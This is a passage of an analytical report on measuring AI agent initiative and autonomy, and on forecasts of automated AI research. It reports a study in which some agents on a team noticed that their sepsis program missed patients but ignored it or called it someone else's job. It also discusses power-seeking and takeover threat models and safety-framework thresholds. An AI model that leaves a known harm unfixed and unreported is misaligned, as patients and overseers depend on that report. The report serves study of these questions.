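An agent's willingness to speak up also depends on its role. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In one task, each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The team's project manager split the work into eight parts, one for each programmer.

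The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often than single agents, found the harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did find it. Some agents that saw the problem ignored it, argued that it didn't need fixing or said it was somebody else's job.

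In one version of the experiment, the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to edit any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. The improvement was 79 points with Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.1 did not improve. Telling *every* programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system and fix problems in other people's modules did not reliably help, so permission to make the repair was evidently not enough.

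The explanation is better supported for the sepsis task, where testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. They accounted for only 16% in a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles. A safety lead alone made little difference to how much misinformation that program recommended, but helped more when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document. The 84% figure does not prove that testing, noticing and fixing caused the gap, because the researchers randomly assigned how the agents were organised but not whether they ran tests. All of the models were also versions of Claude.

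Still, the sepsis results are strong evidence that a model's role can matter as much as the model. A programmer assigned one module must go beyond the assignment to repair the whole system, whereas a single agent is already responsible for all of it. Once the manager names a safety lead, the checks are part of that agent's job and no longer require initiative. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to get a check done than about how to give a model more initiative.

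Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assignment can be sensible, because an agent that goes beyond it may cause harm. But training that teaches an agent not to exceed its authority could also teach it to keep quiet about a colleague's mistake. It would help to test repairing a fault separately from reporting it, since an agent can warn its manager without touching anyone else's code.

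### Capability, propensity or both?

Evaluations should record initiative as both a capability and a propensity, because an agent can be good at recognising what needs doing and still act too often or too rarely.

Initiative is the ability to notice a need, judge whether to act now, and work out what the user has permitted. HALO suggests that checking the evidence is part of this ability. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders from models that had read something in the database or files, and 41% from models that had not. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moments and allowed for differences between models, the gap was still about 9 percentage points.

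The propensity is how readily an agent acts on what it notices. The sepsis experiment shows that this can change with the agent's role while the model stays the same. The two Gemini models show how hard it can be to separate from skill. Suppose it was too early to act whenever an annotator accepted a model's silence or called its action premature, and that help was due at all other times. HALO's figures then imply roughly the following:

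| Model | Acted when help was due | Acted when it was too early |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly 100% | 88% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro may be worse at telling these moments apart, or it may just need less reason to act. A tester could find out by rerunning the scenarios with an instruction to speak up only when confident. If its results then matched those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the original difference was mostly in propensity. If it began to miss many real needs and still made as many false offers as before, it would lack the skill to tell the moments apart.

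A more direct test would give an agent the same files twice, with a problem in them such as an expiring security certificate. In one run, the tester would ask whether anything was wrong and what the agent had permission to do about it. In the other, the tester would assign an ordinary task without mentioning problems. An agent that finds the certificate only in the first run has the capability but not the propensity. If it misses the certificate both times, it needs better skills, and encouraging it to take more initiative would probably just produce more false alarms.

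Evaluators can report the capability much like any other test score, together with the scaffold. For the propensity, they need to report at least two rates, one for acting when action is warranted and one for acting when it isn't, along with the agent's role, instructions and permissions.

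## Agentic profiles

An evaluator who has measured an agent's skill, independence and readiness to act unasked can either combine the results or keep them separate in a profile. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind proposed a profile for AI agents in a 2025 preprint, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A revised version, "Agentic profiles for effective AI governance", appeared in the journal *Nature* in August 2026.

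Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's comparison of seven definitions of an agent led them to four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Each property has a scale from 0 to 5, and an agent's four scores make up its "agentic profile". These are the scales for three of the properties, where the "principal" is whoever directs the agent:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
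|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
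| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Does all of the above, generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Performs all human cognitive tasks |

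Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy levels from SAE International's driving levels. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which is close to the meaning used here. They do not regard A.5 as a target and would accept it only for a well-aligned system with limited abilities and no way to affect anything outside a contained setting.

### The efficacy matrix

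Efficacy combines the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with *constrained* impact can take few actions or causes only small, local and temporary changes. *Intermediate* impact means substantial and lasting change, and *comprehensive* impact approaches full control. In a *mediated* environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a *physical* environment, it handles objects itself.

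| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A robot arm that can only push parcels from one conveyor belt to another scores E.3 because it moves real objects directly, though its effects are small and local. A medical system that suggests diagnoses also scores E.3 if doctors who follow its suggestions change many people's treatment, because it then has intermediate impact in a mediated environment. A program with complete control over a simulated world scores E.3 too.

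If the three degrees of impact and the three environments are each numbered from 1 to 3, every nonzero score is the sum of the two numbers minus 1. The robot arm gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and the medical system gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. This gives a move from a simulation to a mediated environment the same weight as a move from constrained to intermediate impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide whose weights may need adjusting, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

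The arm and the medical system both score E.3, but the arm needs a safety cage and a stop button, while the medical system needs clinical testing and doctors willing to disagree with it. Someone who saw only the score would not know which precautions to take. Efficacy therefore has the same problem as a single ladder, on a smaller scale.

The matrix also has no good place for software that acts directly online. To explain why efficacy matters, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions. But the second adviser doesn't fit any of their environments. The market is not a simulation, no person carries out the trades, and the adviser handles no physical objects. If its impact is intermediate, it scores E.3 in the mediated row but E.4 in the physical one. Coding agents and email assistants don't fit either, so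 this gap affects many of the agents companies now sell. Adding a fourth row for direct digital action would be sensible.

### Four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
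| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets A.3 because it chooses its moves without human oversight, although people start and end the games and fix technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 because it writes its answers alone but relies on a person to start each task and check the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Waymo's car drives itself but may ask a remote human for help in unusual situations.

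These systems can be only partially ranked. Suppose one system ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude then ranks above ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo, but the other three pairs cannot be ranked. Adding up the scores would rank all four, with Waymo at 14, Claude at 13, ChatGPT at 10 and AlphaGo at 7, but it would put Waymo first even though it can only drive.

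The difference between ChatGPT and Claude may be only partly due to tools, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a newer and stronger model. Scoring one model with and without tools would have shown their effect more clearly.

Some of the scores are disputable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo E.1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game and cannot change the rules. But they also say it has complete mastery of that limited environment, which another rater might reasonably treat as comprehensive control of a simulation, or E.3.

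According to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report, the *Nature* article has the same four dimensions as the preprint and profiles the same four systems, none newer than 2024. The report also describes several examples that are not in the preprint. In one, an agent that controls a power grid misreads a change in voltage and reroutes electricity wrongly several times before its supervisor has understood the first alarm. Two others distinguish goal complexity from generality. A system that manages the world's air traffic would have very complex goals in a single field, while a simple household assistant might do easy tasks in many.

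The claim for the framework is also somewhat bolder in the article than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, the framework gives policymakers an "opportunity to develop governance approaches", whereas in the new abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, profiles provide "guidance for effective AI governance". But the framework is still conceptual, with no working measurements for its dimensions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open who should define the levels.

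The age of the examples matters because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is already near the top of the goal complexity scale, with GC.4 for coordinating several objectives on a computer. A 2026 model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis would also get GC.4, unless a rater decided that it could generate its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, citing METR's work, suggest a finer measure that compares the length of the tasks a system completes with the time or steps that people need. The time horizon would then be one dimension of a profile instead of a summary of the whole system.

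### Initiative has no axis

None of the four dimensions measures whether an agent acts on its own initiative. An agent that warns its owner about an expiring security certificate could therefore have the same profile as one that notices the expiry date and does nothing.

Setting one's own goals appears only at GC.5, and an agent has to meet all the lower levels first. The agent that warned its owner set itself a very simple goal, so it would not qualify. An agent that plans very well but never starts anything on its own could still reach GC.4. GC.5 also combines generating goals with interpreting vague ones, which are different abilities. An agent told to "sort out my inbox" has to do a lot of interpreting, but it is acting on a request rather than on its own initiative.

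Initiative also comes up briefly elsewhere in the preprint. ChatGPT's autonomy score is low partly because a person has to start its tasks, although people also start AlphaGo's games and AlphaGo scores higher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that more general agents can pursue objectives they set themselves, but none of their generality levels requires this.

Other profiles use different dimensions but also lack a separate one for initiative. Bent proposes five: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity, and temporal coherence. Bent includes Wooldridge and Jennings's pro-activeness in a history of the word "agent" but does not make initiative its own dimension. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses preference rigidity, independent operation, and goal persistence. Preference rigidity and goal persistence concern how firmly a system holds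 to its aims, regardless of where those aims came from.

Another weakness of the autonomy scale is that its lower levels count tasks, and the range of tasks a system can do is also what generality measures. An A.1 system does a single task, an A.2 system does a range of them and an A.3 system does most of them. Depending on which tasks the rater has in mind, a script that backs up a company's files every night could equally be A.1, because it does one automated task, or A.5, because backing up files is its whole job and nobody oversees it.

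### The washing machine problem

Engineers working on military robots faced this problem two decades ago. In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began a series of workshops on how to describe the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the resulting framework. It gives the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a wash but hardly deserves a high level of autonomy.

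ALFUS deals with this by scoring human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity separately. The washing machine is very independent, but its mission and surroundings are simple. The nightly backup script would have a similar profile, and no rater would need to decide whether one task is "all tasks". The working group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

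Each axis has its own measurements. Those for human independence include the share of a mission during which the operator intervenes, the share of the plan that people prepare in advance, and the operator's workload. One measurement, "robotic initiation", comes close to measuring initiative. At the bottom of its scale, the robot relies on people to decide what it should communicate. Further up, it asks for approval, then starts appropriate conversations with its operator, and at the top it identifies the right people and negotiates with them. But this measurement covers only communication, and ALFUS averages it with the others, so a robot that never volunteered a warning could make up for it by needing little attention.

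Huang and colleagues considered going further and combining the three axes into one index, but thought the result would probably be too simple. They give three designs that would all total 15:

| Design | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The second design does simple jobs with almost no human help, while the third does complicated jobs but only in easy surroundings. The third would be a poor choice for an army that needed a robot for a ruined city, but the total would not show this.

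Averaging caused problems even within an axis. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out a sophisticated mission, however good its tactics are, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of the perception and tactics scores instead of their average. Choosing weights was also difficult. In their example scoring tool, a subtask gets 6 on a measurement with a weight of 1 and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2. They add the weighted scores and divide by two, which gives 7.8. An ordinary weighted average divides by the total weight, 2.2, and gives about 7.1. By their method, a subtask with 10 on both measurements would score 11. They list whether weights should add up to a fixed total as an open question.

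Agentic profiles could borrow an idea from ALFUS. Huang and colleagues propose comparing a robot's scores with the scores its mission requires, and expect the risk to grow with any shortfall. The comparison only works if the axes stay separate, because extra independence doesn't help a robot that can't cope with traffic. Extra independence may even make matters worse, since nobody is at hand when the robot gets into trouble.

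The three axes still overlap. Every mission takes place in some environment, and the working group considered merging mission and environmental complexity before deciding to keep both. It also debated whether an ant and a robot have the same level of autonomy if neither needs a human. These questions remained open after 17 workshops on a much narrower class of machines, so the overlaps in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme are not just due to carelessness. Overlap matters most when someone adds the scores, because the shared part is then counted twice.

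### The case against any levels of autonomy

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, made a more radical criticism. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy altogether.

The panel's main objection is that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and that people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone might hold its course by itself while a person chooses what to photograph and the two share the job of watching for faults, so no single level describes the drone even at that moment. The division could also change during landing.

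The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time. In the panel's account, the trouble began when military planners misread them as a road map, with each level a milestone to reach. The panel concluded that this drew attention to the machine and away from its partnership with the operator, and led to brittle designs that needed additional staff when conditions changed. That conclusion is the judgement of experts who reviewed military programmes, and other causes, such as the rush to get drones into combat, probably contributed to the staffing problems.

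The panel also noticed that skill and initiative do not always go together. A computer may produce better plans than any human without seeming to take the initiative. A system that monitors a vehicle's health may reroute signals on its own, within limits, without finding the best solution. The panel calls both autonomous because, for its purposes, autonomy includes any capability that people delegate to a machine. In this report's terms, the panel is defining permitted autonomy.

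The criticism applies to agentic profiles too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales instead of one, but one of the four is a scale of autonomy much like those the panel rejected. They recognise that an agent's profile changes when it gets new tools or a new deployment, and they recommend reassessing it regularly. But they give Waymo's car one autonomy level for the whole journey, including any moment when it asks a person for help. Huang and colleagues distinguish a system's nominal level from its level at a particular instant, which would help here, although they had not worked out the details.

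Instead of levels, the Defense Science Board offers a set of questions for designers. They cover who performs each function, from steering the vehicle to commanding the mission, and how that changes over the course of a mission. They also cover what the design gives up, for example by working perfectly in expected conditions but failing in surprising ones. These questions are good for a team building a system but less useful to a customer comparing 30 products, who needs short answers in a common format.

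### One number or several

A single number has advantages over a profile. METR's graph became influential because anyone can see a line going up, and a forecaster can calculate how fast. A profile produces four lines, which may change at different rates. A single number also makes it harder for a company to advertise its best result and ignore the others.

METR's measure may also be more reliable, because another team could repeat the procedure and METR reports how uncertain its estimates are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores come from their own reading of what each system can do. If raters can't agree on whether AlphaGo is E.1 or E.3, or whether a script is A.1 or A.5, a profile may look more precise than it is. Cihon and colleagues' raters had trouble agreeing on some attributes of agents, even when they could read the code.

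But doubtful scores are a reason to measure each dimension better. Combining the scores produces a total that is still doubtful and is also ambiguous. A two-point rise in an agent's total over a year could mean that its model can now work in more fields, which might be a reason to give it more work, or that its owner has stopped checking its actions, which might be a reason to watch it more closely.

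It is better to publish the profile and let users rank systems from it for their own purposes. A city that wants to know which systems could hurt people before anyone intervened would look at autonomy and efficacy, and would correctly rank Waymo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Waymo is higher on both. A company that wants help with varied office work would look at goal complexity and generality, and would correctly rank Claude first because it equals Waymo on goal complexity and is higher on generality.

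## Forecasts of automated AI research

A forecast puts a date on an event, so the forecaster has to decide how independent an AI system must be for the event to count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which forecasts systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion.
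- *Agentic planning*: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 and, if so, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. The chance of both is therefore 52%. The two estimates are separate because people might know how to build a capable planner and still prefer a tool that only answers questions. The definition doesn't require initiative, since a system could meet it while pursuing only the objectives people assign.

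Many forecasts of AGI require much less of a system than forecasts of automated AI research do. The Direct Approach, a method from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing it would take to train a model whose writing a judge could not distinguish from a human expert's over a given length of text. The resulting date is when a model could imitate experts' answers. Forecasting a system that could seize power requires several more assumptions, including that somebody lets the system act.

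Imitation can still lead to action, because a model that perfectly imitated an engineer at a keyboard would produce the engineer's next command, and a scaffold could run it. But the method does not predict when companies will build such scaffolds and trust them with months of work.

### What counts as an automated researcher

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, defines its milestones by what an AI company would give up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say an Automated Coder has arrived when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone while people still decided what the code was for.

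The group's next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define it as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers with no AI. This milestone does require autonomy, because without human researchers the AI must fix failed experiments and choose the next ones itself.

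However, SAR compares a laboratory of only AIs with a laboratory of only people, and leaves out the mixed laboratories that companies actually use. Suppose a laboratory of AIs makes progress twice as fast as a laboratory of people, while a mixed laboratory goes five times as fast. The AIs would have reached SAR, but a company with a mixed laboratory would lose more than half its speed if it dismissed its human researchers.

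In an early 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a milestone called a "self-sufficient AI population". Cotra defines it as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could go on making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

| Milestone | Test | What people may still do |
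|---|---|---|
| Expert imitation | Writing passes for an expert's | Everything except write the answer |
| Automated Coder | AI for coding is worth more than all the human engineers | Choose and direct the research |
| SAR | AI researchers alone beat the best human researchers alone | Manage the company, and help if they add anything |
| Self-sufficient population | AIs could survive and multiply without people | Nothing essential |

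Cotra's milestone demands the most initiative, since no humans would be alive to report a failing generator. It also depends on deployment, because even if AIs could run power plants, the AI population would not be self-sufficient while people still ran them. Cotra regards this as an advantage, expecting AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with Cotra about the future, not just about the meaning of "AGI".

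Self-sufficiency is a late milestone because it also requires mines, chip factories and robots. AI could take over research long before it could maintain its own power grid, and Cotra acknowledges that AI systems might even take over the world while still depending on people for physical work. Early warning of either event requires an earlier milestone.

### A date for autonomy from evidence about assistance

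The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update reports that all its authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

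The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI (about 2^0.8). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

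According to a summary by Globaia, a science-communication group, METR found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. In the parts of model training that matter most, AI was not yet making major contributions entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The main evidence for when AI will replace researchers is therefore a measurement of how much it helps them. Outsiders can't easily check that measurement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

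Lifland and colleagues use several methods to get from today's speedup to a date for SAR:

| What they extrapolate | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

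The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Most rely on recent progress at one or two companies, and extrapolating speedup requires assuming that the last steps from helping researchers to replacing them will come at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) similarly criticizes forecasters across the field for extending trends in things that are easy to measure instead of measuring how close AI is to doing AI research.

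The group's earlier method had the same problem. It used METR's time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, but in August Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite one would.

Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This forecast is more like Carlsmith's than like a forecast of SAR, because a takeover requires systems that plan and act, whether or not they could do the work of a laboratory's staff.

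### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

A more direct approach is to ask who is in charge of each piece of research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that AI companies regularly publish the share of their research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The quotation marks around "leads" in Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* are somewhat justified, because Claude worked under human supervision and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings.

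Leading research is clearly different from writing most of the code. *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (State of AI, 2026) reports that in May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. The article objects to a viral post that presented this share of code as a share of engineers. A forecaster who treated 80% as the share of research that AI had automated would make a similar mistake.

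The word "leads" still doesn't specify who chose the project. Claude could lead by designing and running experiments on a question that a researcher chose, which is executive autonomy, or by choosing the question itself. These two abilities may improve at different rates. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In every case, a person had started the session and chosen its subject.

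It is also unclear how much of the rise from 1% to 26% came from better models. Some of it may have come from managers letting Claude run projects it could already have run in February. If so, the trend partly measures permitted autonomy and could slow once Claude has all the projects it can handle. The tasks people still lead are probably also the hardest to hand over, so extending a straight line through these two points would be a poor way to predict when the share will reach 100%.

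### Why the human share matters so much

Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old speed, and that no two parts can happen at once. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The table uses *s* = 10 as an illustration, not as an estimate of how fast Claude works.

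| Share done by AI | Overall speedup | Speedup if AI took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Two laboratories with the same model could therefore differ fourfold in speed because one lets AI do 90% of the work and the other 26%. A milestone that specifies only how good the model is at its tasks does not capture this difference.

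When AI does 26% of the work, making it faster barely increases the overall speedup, because people still do the other 74%. When AI does 90%, either halving the human share to 5% or doubling the AI's speed raises the speedup from 5.3 to 6.9. Supervision also counts as human work. If people check everything the AI does in the 90% case, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work themselves, the speedup drops from 5.3 to 3.6.

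These speedups apply to labour, but research also needs computing time for experiments. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as being as useful as having employees work five times faster, but says this would not necessarily make research five times faster.

Experts disagree widely about how much labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has estimated that it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, interprets this as a gain of about 40-fold. Redwood itself guesses that about fivefold would be enough. On Redwood's guess, the laboratory in the 90% row would roughly double its pace of progress, but on Anthropic's estimate it would fall far short.

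The formula also helps interpret METR's result. Even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, labour would speed up by a factor of only 1.35, which is too little to explain a 1.7-fold speedup in progress. Most of the gain would have to come from people working faster with AI's help on the other 74%, which fits what METR found.

### Testing the choice of experiments

Part of the human share is deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this separately from coding skill by having the model direct a fixed coding agent. The model describes an experiment, the agent runs it on a single chip and reports the result, and the model decides what to do next. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing over five days. In a sample task, it chooses training text in nine languages from a pool ten times larger than it can use, to make a small language model as accurate as possible.

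Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to direct the same coding agent, with at least two on each of the eight tasks. They used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline and scored each model by how much less computing it needed to match it. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multipliers, which reflect how soon they reach a good result, had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

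TasteVal supplies the research problem and, in its main version, a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result meant anything. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

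Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the result may reflect the tasks more than a weakness of AI.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's August model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that better research judgment alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution come faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. These forecasts assume that the trend continues and that models are improving just as fast at choosing problems, a skill TasteVal doesn't measure.

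In a second calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn used an economic model in which AI progress can sustain itself if each gain in capability increases research effort by enough. In a fully automated laboratory, the TasteVal trend would be enough to sustain progress across most of the plausible range of returns to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the trend would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and never if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Whether an intelligence explosion happens can therefore depend on how autonomous the laboratory is, even if the models are equally good at designing experiments.

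### Does autonomy follow competence?

A forecaster could accept all this and still leave autonomy out of the milestone, expecting it to arrive soon after competence. *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"*, an essay from before GPT-5, argues that people confuse discussions of risk by using "AGI" for systems both with and without agency. But it also predicts that developers who built a non-agentic AGI first would quickly make it agentic, because agency may be relatively easy to "bolt on".

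Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect something similar: systems that plan are useful, the most effective training methods may produce them, and planning may emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated in other ways.

Good evidence supports this view where the goal is clear. A simple loop turns a chatbot into a coding agent, and Anthropic made Claude Code more autonomous for many users by changing a default setting. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write the code, it performed about as well as when it directed a separate coding agent, at about half the cost. Even if permission explains much of the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research, the rise took only six months.

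The evidence is much weaker for work in which nobody supplies the goal. Most of the agents that Kozachek and Srivastava left alone with folders of problems produced nothing, and a scaffold cannot fix this if the model is bad at recognising which problems matter. A company can remove an approval step in a minute, but it may need months of results before it can trust an agent to choose good research directions.

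A delay matters more when the milestone is closer. A two-year gap between competence and autonomy would hardly have changed Carlsmith's forecast for 2070, but it would be longer than the whole time remaining in a forecast of SAR in 2027.

Some researchers expect full automation of AI research to take much longer. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a split between observers who think fully automated AI research is on the way and others who see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

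The AI Futures Project's 2027 is a date for SAR, when AI outperforms human researchers, while Erdil's 2040 is a date for full automation, when people have no work left to do. A company can reach SAR while its people still do valuable work. If they kept even 10% of the work, no improvement in AI could speed up the whole by more than ten times. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how quickly models are improving and still give dates years apart if they are forecasting different events.

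## Safety frameworks, law and proposed limits

Every rule about dangerous AI needs a trigger, a fact about a system that brings extra precautions into force. If a government defines the trigger badly, it restricts the wrong systems. The trigger could be what a model can do, how much computing power was used to train it, or how much freedom people give it. Most current rules use capability or computing power. Three leading companies once had a separate trigger for autonomy, but all three replaced it.

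### How autonomy lost its own threshold

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each requires. The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treated autonomy as a danger in itself.

| Company | Original threshold | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autonomous replication and adaptation (2023) | A checkpoint that prompts further testing, and a new threshold for AI research (2024) |
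| OpenAI | "Model autonomy", one of four tracked risks (2023) | "AI self-improvement" as a tracked risk, with long-range autonomy left as a topic for research (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Acquiring resources and running copies of itself on rented hardware (2024) | Thresholds for automating AI research and for reasoning that could undermine human control (2025) |

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company chose autonomous replication as a threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that a model with these abilities, at the level first considered, didn't need the stronger safeguards. That conclusion is reasonable, since independence does little harm without some other dangerous ability. But a model that can run unattended for weeks and is mediocre at research may now cross no threshold.

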